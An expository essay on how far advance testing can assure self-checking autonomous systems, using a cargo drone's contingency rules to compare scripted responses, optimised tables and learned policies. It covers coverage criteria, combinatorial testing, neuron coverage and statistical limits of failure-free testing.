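# How far advance testing can assure autonomous systems that check themselves: scripted responses and learned policies

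## Self-checking systems, scripted responses and learned policies

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and chooses how to reach it. Examples include driverless cars, underwater survey vehicles and delivery drones. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation by the system's surroundings. A robot on an assembly line may work without help, but its builders control everything it meets and can predict each of its decisions. An autonomous system works in places where its builders cannot control everything it meets or predict every decision it makes.

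Before acting, many such systems perform a self-check, estimating whether they can carry out the action and what could go wrong. Depending on the result, the system goes ahead, changes the plan or falls back on something safer. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar check, in which a machine assesses whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it. This design needs a self model, which describes the machine's parts and what each should be doing, and a safety model, which describes where safe behaviour ends. A self-check can wrongly allow an action that the system cannot do safely (a false acceptance) or wrongly block one that it could have done (a false refusal).

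Before an autonomous system that checks itself enters service, engineers can test it, simulate it and prove theorems about it. At some point, further testing teaches them nothing new. That point may differ between systems that follow rules written by people and systems that learned their behaviour through training.

### A cargo drone in flight

In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, written for the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) sketch an unmanned aircraft system (UAS) mission that will serve as the running example. A cargo drone flies from airport A to airport B, with airport C as its alternate. It crosses a motorway, keeps clear of no-fly zones around wind parks and may meet bad weather. One remote pilot will probably supervise several such aircraft for economic reasons, and the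 radio link can fail, so the drone must sometimes decide for itself whether to continue, divert to C, return to A or land where it can.

It does this in a loop. First it senses its own condition: the battery charge, the state of the motors, the quality of the satellite fix and the communications link. Some faults are easier to find than others. Fisher and colleagues describe a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If it reports only 10 times a second, the fault is plain, but if it reports wrong values on schedule, the fault is harder to catch.

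Next the drone estimates what it can still do, usually by comparing the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to reach a landing place. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes an optional setting that turns the aircraft for home when its estimated remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get back, plus a margin. The aircraft therefore turns back earlier when home is far away.

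*PRREACH* (2025), a risk assessment method for drones, estimates the risk to other people from two maps, one for the probability of hitting a person and one for the probability of hitting a building. Both maps are smooth curves that approximate the density of people and buildings in Philadelphia's city blocks.

The drone now chooses an action, carries it out, and starts the loop again, because its action and the passage of time have changed the situation. *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) shows this loop in simulated flights of a small survey drone. When the battery is low, the drone abandons its mission and flies back to the charging pad. If it can't see the pad when it arrives, it searches in a spiral. When the battery is critically low, it lands on the spot because flying home has become more dangerous. Engineers call simulations like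 these closed-loop because they follow a system together with the world it acts on over time.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, most drones today rely on pre-defined procedures, each triggered by a threshold, for situations that engineers can foresee, such as a lost link, a failed engine, low fuel or another aircraft on a collision course. In one published concept for deliveries to an offshore wind farm, the drone has only two such procedures: it returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea. The three researchers call these responses tactical because they deal with the immediate problem without considering the purpose of the flight. They want to add a strategic layer, in which onboard software draws up several mission plans, scores each for mission success and the aircraft's survival, and may drop or reorder goals. Of two plans that achieve every goal, the one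 that keeps a landing site within reach would rank higher. So far the work consists of a set of requirements and a literature survey, and the architecture and flight tests are still to come. The proposal also makes assurance harder, because an engineer can read through a list of thresholds, whereas a planner composes plans that nobody has seen before. Nagarajan and colleagues want to use flight tests to look for unexpected behaviour when the parts are combined.

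Suppose, then, that the cargo drone carries five written rules of today's kind:

- Energy rule: if the estimated remaining flight time falls below the time needed to reach B plus a ten-minute reserve, divert to C.
- Link rule: if the link to the operator fails for thirty seconds, return to A.
- Weather rule: if the weather ahead exceeds the drone's limits, divert to C.
- Range rule: if A, B and C all lie beyond the estimated range, land on the nearest clear ground.
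- Priority rule: if several rules apply at once, take the most severe action, in the order continue, divert, return, land.

The priority rule copies one from PX4. According to *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, an older edition of the manual, PX4 takes the more severe action when its own procedures conflict.

### Written, computed or trained

Each of the first four rules is a scripted response, an action that people fixed in advance for a named condition. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, built a larger script for simulated electric aircraft and compared it with software trained to make the same decision. Their script checks whether the aircraft has enough flight time left and whether the hazard on the path and at the destination is within a limit. If either check fails, the script looks for the shortest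 acceptable route to a landing site through a network of corridors. If the network has none, it tries a straight line.

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, produced by training and usually stored in a neural network. Alvarez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. An aircraft received 1.0 for reaching its destination, 0.5 for reaching an alternative site, and −2.0 for running out of energy. If the trained network diverts when the battery is low, it does so because diverting brought higher rewards in the simulator, not because it contains a written rule to divert.

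The same holds for other trained aircraft software. *WaveLander* (2026) presents a policy for landing a drone on a platform that rocks with the waves. The drone holds its position or backs off when it is close to a badly tilted platform, and lands during a safe interval. This timing comes from the design of the reward. The software contains no explicit prediction of the platform's motion that an engineer could check, even though the drone appears to anticipate it.

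Between the script and the network lies the optimised table, a list of best actions by situation that a computer works out from a model of the problem. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, is the best-known case. As Alvarez and colleagues recount, its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process: they specified, for every situation s and action a, the probability P of each next situation s′ and a reward R. A procedure called value iteration then computes the worth of each action. In its simplest form the equation is

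Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The computer applies the equation again and again until the values settle, and the table then lists the action with the highest Q for each situation. Sharma, Kraske and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of risk-aware MDP and POMDP contingency management autonomy for UAS*, treat a drone with a failing motor or battery as a problem of this type, and their solution chooses between emergency landing, flight termination and continuing. Nobody writes the entries of such a table by hand and nobody trains it on examples. Its quality rests on the probabilities and rewards that went in.

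People shape learned policies too, through the reward and the list of permitted actions. A policy cannot choose an action that its designers left out, however long it trains. An earlier design in the same line of work, *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (2023), included a "land now" action with a penalty attached. (AAM stands for advanced air mobility, meaning air taxis and urban cargo flights.) The action list of Alvarez and colleagues includes changing heading, taking no action, and returning to the assigned route, but not landing immediately.

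In simulated traffic, the better of two learned policies brought 95.2% of aircraft to a landing site, against 76.1% for the script and 46.2% for aircraft with no contingency software. Under the script, 21.8% of aircraft lost the ability to navigate inside a hazard region, compared with 0.07% under the policy. A stricter hazard limit did not solve the script's problems, because longer detours then drained more batteries. The result shows that a sensible-looking rule can perform badly when it accounts only for nearby hazards. But the policy had trained on about 798 million operations in the same simulator used to test it, the hazard region stayed still throughout the test, and a few of the policy's flight paths had odd features that might rule them out in practice. The figures do not measure how either design would cope with conditions that the simulator lacks.

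Real designs often mix the types, so each part of a system has to be classified as scripted or learned separately. PX4's return setting is a script that takes an estimate as its input, and a trained network could supply that estimate without any change to the rule. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) combine the types for emergency landings in *Drones that Think on their Feet*. Conventional software finds flat surfaces, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) ranks up to five of them and looks again from close up, and an ordinary controller flies the descent. They considered it too risky to let the model do everything and too brittle to write every recovery rule by hand. They have tested this design only in simulation. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) instead puts rules around a trained core, adding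 a safety filter to a learned policy that keeps small drones apart. The filter is meant for use when satellite navigation deteriorates.

### What a test can be a test of

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether it behaves as intended where it will operate, and so whether the requirements were the right ones. The script of Alvarez and colleagues illustrates the difference. According to their written summary, it reroutes an aircraft when the hazard value at its destination is above zero, but in their pseudocode it does so only when the value exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.2. Verification can find this mismatch by comparing the two descriptions. Deciding whether zero or 0.2 is the better limit is a matter of validation, because it requires knowing how dangerous real destinations with such values are.

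Either kind of finding holds only for certain conditions. A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The automotive industry, which coined the term "operational design domain", includes weather, geography, time of day and road features. The cargo drone's domain might be the routes between A, B and C, by day, without icing, in winds up to 25 knots. A perfect test record inside that domain would not show how the drone performs at night.

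Exhaustive testing means running every distinguishable case within a stated model of inputs, internal states and event sequences. The number of cases depends on the model. If each condition in the five rules is treated as either true or false, there are few cases, but they multiply quickly once timing and order matter. Leahy and colleagues rule out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify autonomous systems because such systems meet too wide a variety of situations. Their objection applies to the situations a system meets in the world, so engineers might still be able to test every case in a small model of one component.

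### Four places to be wrong

A self-checking system can have errors in its rule, the estimate that feeds the rule, its model of the world, or the list of conditions its designers foresaw. The cargo drone can have all four kinds of error.

Suppose that late in the flight the battery runs lower than planned, and C is close while A has dropped out of range. The energy rule selects C. Then the link fails, and the link rule selects A. Returning ranks as more severe than diverting, so the priority rule turns the drone towards A, which it cannot reach. The range rule does not trigger while C is still within range. By the time it does, the drone has flown too far to reach C either, and it lands in a field. Every sensor reading and estimate was correct. The fault is in the priority rule, and testing each rule by itself would not have found it.

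The estimate can be wrong even when the rules are correct. The script by Alvarez and colleagues calculates the required flight time as distance divided by airspeed, which ignores wind. A flight of 40 nautical miles at 100 knots takes 24 minutes in still air but almost 27 against a 10-knot headwind. A drone with 25 minutes of charge would pass the check and run out before arriving, which is a false acceptance. Fisher and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, perhaps unintentionally. Their self model defines a drone's antenna as working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. Their monitor infers from a damaged antenna that the drone cannot send, but the definition supports only the weaker conclusion that sending or receiving has failed. They acknowledge that the drone may still be able to send, in which case an emergency landing based on the monitor's conclusion would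 be a false refusal.

The drone can also fail because its model of the world is wrong. The range rule sends it to the nearest clear ground, and software that looks for clear ground often looks for flat surfaces. Water is also flat, as noted in a survey that Ortiz and colleagues cite, so the drone may measure the surface and follow its rule correctly but still descend into a lake. Leahy and colleagues note that most autonomous systems need some model of their surroundings, and that nobody yet has a clear method for verifying that the model matches those surroundings.

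Finally, the list of conditions may be incomplete. In the mission that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, an accident on the motorway can bring rescue helicopters into the drone's path. None of the five rules covers helicopters, so the drone flies on. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification commonly assumes a system's hazards are finite, identifiable in advance and unchanging during its life. They doubt that this is true of complex autonomous systems.

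Evidence about one of these places is not evidence about the others. A proof that the five rules never send the drone out of reach of its last airport would not cover the wind. A year of flight logs with range estimates accurate to the minute would not reveal the fault in the priority rule, and neither the proof nor the logs would reveal the lake or the helicopters. Different errors can also produce the same outward behaviour. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that breaks the speed limit because it has the wrong value for the limit with a car that speeds because its software rates speeding as the best way to avoid a crash. A speed camera would record the same thing in both cases, but the first car needs a better estimate and the second, if it needs anything, needs a different rule.

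A learned policy still has the four places, but some of them are harder to examine separately. The network of Alvarez and colleagues receives the energy left, the energy used in each time step and the distance to the destination. The script turns the first two into a remaining flight time, which an engineer can compare with a flight log. The network turns the same inputs into a change of heading and may not calculate a flight time at all, so an engineer cannot tell from a wrong turn whether the estimate or the rule was at fault. The model of the world is the simulator, and the list of foreseen conditions is the set of conditions it was configured to produce. In one stage of this experiment, those included winds between 0 and 10 knots and none stronger.

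## When every case can be tested

Whether engineters can test every case depends on how they describe the cases. Suppose ten conditions describe the cargo drone's situation: whether it can reach each of the three airports, the radio link, the weather ahead, the wind, the motors, the satellite fix, the battery temperature and the weight of the cargo. Each condition has three values. For example, the link may be up, down for less than thirty seconds, or down for longer. An airport may be in range with at least ten minutes to spare, in range with less than that, or out of range. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible situations. At one second per test, a computer can run them all in about 16 hours.

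There are far more cases to test when the order of events matters. Five such situations in a row can form 59,049⁵ = 3⁵⁰ different sequences, or about 7 × 10²³. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 23 billion years.

### Memory, timing and continuous quantities

Running those sequences would reveal nothing more about the drone's five rules than testing each situation separately. The rules depend only on the present situation, and the three link values already account for the thirty-second countdown.

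Suppose the engineers add memory in the form of a latch, so that the drone never goes back from a severe action to a milder one. Its response to the fifth situation now depends on the four before it, but only through one stored value, the most severe action so far, which can be continue, divert, return or land. A tester who can set that value directly needs 4 × 59,049 = 236,196 tests, which take less than three days. Testers have to run whole sequences only if they can't set the memory directly or it has too many possible values to list. An onboard planner that composes its own mission plans would come much closer to requiring this than the latch does. Even then, testers could skip many sequences if passing a manoeuvre from its starting state implied passing it from the states along the way, a property called determinacy.

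Timing also multiplies the cases. In a one-hour flight, the link failure and the weather warning can each begin in any of 3,600 seconds. With everything else fixed, that gives about 13 million pairs of starting times, which would take 150 days to test at one second each. Nearly all these pairs are equivalent for the script, because its action depends only on the order of the events and the length of the outage. A tester can rely on this only if the program handles events in the order they occur.

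Continuous quantities, such as wind speed and battery temperature, are the worst of the three. If the drone stores each of ten sensor readings as a 16-bit number, each reading has 65,536 possible values, and together they have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, not counting sequences of readings. The number of combinations is finite because a digital computer can hold only finitely many numbers, but it is far too large to test them all.

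### Letting one test stand for many

Testers of scripts can read the rules, so they avoid most of this work by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the system treats alike. The drone's five rules don't depend on the wind, the motors, the satellite fix, the temperature or the cargo. They use three values for airport B (in range with the reserve, in range without it, out of range) and two values each for A, C, the link and the weather. That makes 3 × 2⁴ = 48 classes, and testing one case from each takes less than a minute in total.

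Working through the 48 classes by hand shows that the rules are worse than the earlier example suggested. In ten classes, the drone turns back towards A although A is out of range and B or C is in range. In eight more, it diverts to C although C is out of range and A or B is in range. A tester will notice these 18 faults only by comparing the drone's action with a requirement such as "never head for an airport out of range". If the tester works out the expected actions from the five rules instead, all 48 tests pass.

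Testers who can read the rules can also see where mistakes are likely. If B is 24 minutes away, the energy rule should divert the drone when less than 34 minutes of flight time remain. A tester would try the boundary values, which are just below 34, exactly 34 and just above it, because a programmer can easily write "at most" in place of "less than". One such test, with a hazard value just above zero at the destination, would have exposed the mismatch between Alvarez and colleagues' written summary and their pseudocode.

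Testers who use an equivalence class assume that the software treats every case in it alike, and they can be wrong. Under the link rule, outages of 40 and 260 seconds belong to the same class. But if the program stores the number of seconds in eight bits, it can count only to 255. At 256 seconds the count returns to zero, the program stops applying the link rule, and the drone turns round and heads for B again. A tester who tried only the 40-second outage from this class would miss the fault.

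### Coverage of the code

Larger programs have too many classes to list, so engineers often measure how much of the code their tests run. Aviation's main measure for life-critical software is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). According to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page by the US standards institute NIST, MC/DC requires tests to make every decision in the code take every possible outcome and every condition in a decision take every possible value, and to show that each condition can independently change the decision's outcome.

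The drone's range rule is one decision with three conditions, which are that airports A, B and C are each out of range. These conditions have eight combinations, but four tests satisfy MC/DC. In one test, all three airports are out of range and the drone lands. In each of the other three, a different airport is the only one in range, so the drone does not land.

In its strict form, the criterion needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, because each condition requires a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone. If each test is drawn as a dot and each pair is joined by a line, there are n lines. The lines cannot form a loop, because going around one would change each condition on it once and never change it back, so the path could not return to its starting test. Drawing n lines without a loop requires at least n + 1 dots. A decision with ten conditions therefore needs at least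 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to run every combination.

Suppose the programmer writes the drone's rules as a chain. The drone lands if no airport is in range; otherwise it returns if the link is lost, diverts if energy is short or the weather is bad, and continues if none of these applies. Five tests then satisfy MC/DC for the whole chain:

| Airports in range | Link | Weather ahead | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
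| None | Up | Within limits | Land |
| A only | Lost | Within limits | Return to A |
| B only, with reserve | Up | Within limits | Continue |
| C only | Up | Within limits | Divert to C |
| A, C, and B with reserve | Up | Beyond limits | Divert to C |

The drone does the right thing in all five tests, and the tests miss all 18 faults. Each fault appears in a combination of circumstances that the criterion does not require testers to try. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that code coverage is important for software components but does not necessarily indicate that the tests of the entire autonomous system were adequate or complete. NIST, citing a NASA study, also reports that MC/DC usually costs 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget.

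### Pairs, triples and the causes of failure

Combinatorial testing starts from the inputs instead of the code. The tester chooses a number t and makes sure that every combination of values of any t conditions appears in at least one test. A table of tests with this property is called a covering array.

The drone's ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so nine tests would be enough if none overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the smallest possible number. The triples have 120 × 27 = 3,240 combinations. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a set of 45 tests that covers every triple for twelve conditions with three values each.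 With two of those conditions removed, the same tests can cover every triple for the drone in 45 seconds.

The saving grows with the number of conditions. According to NIST, the size of a covering array is proportional to vᵗ log n for n conditions with v values each. Adding conditions therefore requires few extra tests, and NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 conditions. Adding values or raising t requires many more tests. Covering every combination of six of the drone's conditions would take at least 3⁶ = 729 tests.

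This approach is worthwhile only if failures depend on a few conditions at a time. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 that found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. An early summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, gave a maximum of four to six factors across six studies and called the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* now refers to thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involved no more than six variables. If t is at least as large as the number of factors in any failure, covering all t-way combinations is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", adds "within reason", and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every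 defect.

Testing all pairs is often not enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which such tests could identify from 50% to 97% of software faults. For the drone, a test set that covers all pairs must include a lost link with airport A out of range. But B and C may also be out of range in that test, in which case the drone correctly lands and the test misses the fault. A set that covers all triples must include a lost link with A out of range and C in range, and in that test the drone heads for an airport it cannot reach.

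Covering arrays also help to check the equivalence classes. NIST gives a condition under which tests execute every branch of a program, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision. Let M be the proportion of t-way combinations that the tests cover, and B the smallest proportion of combinations that triggers any branch. The tests execute every branch if M + B > 1. A covering array has M = 1, so the condition holds if some combination triggers each branch. If a branch still doesn't run, the tester should choose different input values or raise t. This check would miss the fault in the drone's eight-bit counter, because the counter returns to zero without passing through any branch.

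The evidence for the six-factor limit comes only from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that needed nine conditions to coincide would occur very rarely, and engineers who saw it once might never work out the cause. The evidence also concerns factors that a tester can vary. Some bugs depend on indirect factors, such as timing or what the program did earlier. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, expect combinatorial tests to find these bugs reliably only if those factors are present during testing. If the drone had a latch, 45 tests that always started from a fresh flight would not cover its triples.

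### Why a neural network has no convenient classes

If a neural network received only the drone's ten conditions in their three-valued form, a tester could run all 59,049 inputs in the same 16 hours and record the network's entire behaviour, even though training had produced it. An optimised table over the same ten conditions would be just as easy to check. But learned policies usually take finer inputs. The network of Alvarez and colleagues receives quantities such as the energy left and the distance to the destination as numbers, so its tester needs some way to let one tested value represent others.

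Many networks divide all possible inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Inputs that produce positive totals in the same units form a region, because the network applies the same linear formula to all of them.

These regions are a poor substitute for the branches of a script for two reasons. The first is that there can be too many to test. In a network with ten inputs and a single layer of 100 units, each unit divides the ten-dimensional input space with a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries create up to about 19 trillion regions. Testing that many regions once each, at a million tests a second, would take more than seven months. Networks with several layers can have far more regions.

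The other reason is that one test point cannot represent its whole region, because the network may choose different actions within it. The scores for "turn left" and "turn right" both vary across a region, so "turn left" may score higher at one end and "turn right" at the other. A script's branch usually corresponds to a situation that an engineer had in mind, such as a lost link, so the engineer knows what the drone should do throughout it. A region is a by-product of training and comes with no such requirement. Tools that prove properties of networks can use the linear formulas, but a tester who samples one point per region cannot.

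Testers can instead define classes by what the inputs mean to people, but the network may group inputs differently. In a guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software makes it stop for anything in a certain shade of red, whatever its shape. The software would pass a test that treated stop signs as one class. Hand-written software is not always easier to test. The Department also cautions that large, complex algorithms can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even if they involve no machine learning. The drone's inputs can be divided into 48 classes because its script is short.

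### Counting active neurons

Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from ordinary code coverage. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single input exercises nearly all of it. Networks differ from one another in the numbers they learned.

Researchers therefore looked for an equivalent of code coverage inside the network. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) credits Pei and colleagues with the first such measure, neuron coverage, the percentage of units that at least one test activates. Later measures were more demanding. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), DeepGauge divides each unit's range of output values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. DeepCover adapts MC/DC to the units of neighbouring layers, and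 DeepCT, which draws on combinatorial testing, counts combinations of units within a layer.

Neuron coverage soon proved too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an earlier experiment in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the units, and it reports finding further misbehaviour after coverage had reached 100%. This is a serious defect for a tester who wants to know when to stop, because faults can remain after coverage is complete.

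The stricter measures were not clearly better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven of them across six network-dataset pairs and five test set sizes, 210 configurations in all. For each configuration, the researchers checked whether sets of tests with higher coverage also exposed more faults, and they concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* also found coverage ineffective for deciding which tests to run first.

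Other researchers have blamed the particular measures rather than the idea of neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) points out that most measures divide a unit's continuous output into separate states, such as active and inactive, and examine units one at a time although units act together. It proposes a measure based on the combined outputs of each layer and reports that this measure does correlate with a test set's ability to reveal faults. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that neuron coverage misses faults in feature maps, the grids of numbers that filters in an image network produce, and therefore focuses on them.

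The most favourable result comes from *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which measured coverage of "critical pathways" through the network. In every model and with every variant of the method, tests that covered more of these pathways failed more often. But that work was designed to locate the parts of a network that cause failures, and a measure can do this well without indicating how many failures remain once the tests have covered every pathway. NIST, on a page updated in June 2026, still considers it far from clear that neuron coverage is significantly related to correctness and safety.

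For learned components, NIST itself proposes measuring combinations of inputs, since this does not require looking inside the software. For a driving system, the inputs might be rain, lighting, road markings and pedestrians. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests of all combinations of three inputs found every type of fault in automated driving functions, while random and search-guided tests did not do so in every experiment. NIST also attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Tests that covered only combinations of three might not have included all four together.

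It is uncertain whether the six-factor limit holds for neural networks. One likely explanation for the limit in ordinary software is that programmers write decisions with only a few conditions. A network has no such decisions, and each of its outputs may depend on every input. "Rain at dusk" also describes an enormous number of camera images, and a network that handles one correctly may fail on another. Input coverage therefore shows which named circumstances the testers have forgotten to try, but testing a circumstance gives less assurance for a network than for a script.

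### Billions to trillions of combinations

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Its guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature to sun angle, and adds terrain, background traffic, adversaries and teammates. If each factor has only three values, 19 factors give more than a billion combinations and 26 give about 2.5 trillion. These figures leave out the distances, quantities and timing that the guidebook also mentions, so the estimate is probably low.

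The guidebook also states that fast simulations can examine a system's performance over trillions of scenarios, but a simulation has to simplify each scenario to run that many. This is consistent with the guidebook's statement elsewhere that such a system can interact with the world in too many ways for the whole system to be tested comprehensively. The most accurate tests, in realistic exercises, are slow and expensive and can examine only a few circumstances.

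The department advises alternating between the two. Testers first run large batches of cheap tests on individual components to find where performance starts to break down. They then use realistic tests for the conditions likely to be most informative, since a test that the system will obviously pass or fail provides little evidence. If the realistic results differ from the simulated ones, the simulation's models or assumptions are usually flawed, and the testers should fix them before running the batches again. Repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much the results vary, but not how the system would behave in other conditions. The number of trouble-free hours needed to rule out a rare failure is a separate statistical question.

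Exhaustive testing can still succeed for a component such as the drone's script. The tester needs a finite list of inputs and stored states, a way to set each of them, software that always responds identically to the same input and state, and a known correct answer for every case. Once the 59,049 tests are done, the tester learns nothing more about the script by repeating them, within that model of its inputs and states. A network with continuous inputs has no comparable stopping point, because the tester may learn something new from each further input.

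Even for the script, the result is only as complete as the model. The tests assume that C is in range, and the ten conditions leave out the rescue helicopters. Adding helicopters as an eleventh condition with three values would raise the number of cases from 59,049 to 177,147, which would take about two days to test. But the engineers could not discover the omission from the original test results and would have to learn about the helicopters from someone who knows the motorway.

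## What failure-free testing shows about rare failures

Engineers who cannot test every case can test a sample and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose the cargo drone makes 3,000 test flights without a failure. If each flight independently had a probability p of failing, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 1 in 1,000, that is about 5%, so either the drone fails less often than that or the testers were unusually lucky.

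The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let a be the chance of such luck that the engineers will tolerate. They need enough flights n to make (1 − p)ⁿ no larger than a. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/a) / −ln(1 − p), and since −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small,

n ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so the engineers need about 3/p flights without a failure. The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of p or worse would fail at least once in at least 95% of such test programmes. The probability that this drone's failure rate is below p also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

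Under this rule, each additional success lowers the bound, but by less than the one before. Halving the bound takes twice as many successful flights, and after 3,000 successes, one more lowers it by only a third of a millionth.

### Requirements of one failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate this into about a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years, which does not seem excessive for one system among many on board. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, or 342 years by a thousand.

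Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this to software. A program with a fault fails at random because its inputs arrive at random, even though the program does not wear out and is in one sense simply correct or incorrect. They assume that each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, so a program that handles K inputs an hour fails within t hours with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ. They also treat the program as a black box, so testers see only whether it fails. They require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the figure above. At that rate, a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

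They then examine ways around this result, such as repairing each bug as testers find it and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over its first six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

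Running the tests faster than real time helps more, but only for systems that seldom make decisions. If a system makes one decision an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 32 years. At one decision a day, it falls to 16 months. The drone's contingency rules don't qualify, because the software has to evaluate them throughout the flight, even though few flights trigger them. Testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

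Another possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can show that the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10⁷ hours. Testers could run the system for a century and would probably see no joint failure. In an experiment where joint failures were common enough to observe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more of them than independence predicts.

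Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by the Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They assume that the rate is constant but unknown. If an observer starts with no opinion about the rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can therefore give even odds that the system will survive another thousand. Even odds on surviving 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation first.

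An observer can claim higher reliability from the same failure-free testing only by having more confidence in the product beforehand, so Littlewood and Strigini ask what could justify that confidence. A developer's record is weak evidence. If all n of a developer's past projects succeeded, an observer who began with no opinion should estimate the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance of failure is still one in twelve. A proof may contain an error, and it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings. In their view, combining such evidence with testing helps, but not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

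One proposed solution is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure, provided that they can generate realistic ones. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

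### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A car that matches this rate gets through any one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For confidence C, the number of miles is

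n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which is the earlier formula in different symbols. With C at 95%, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive them.

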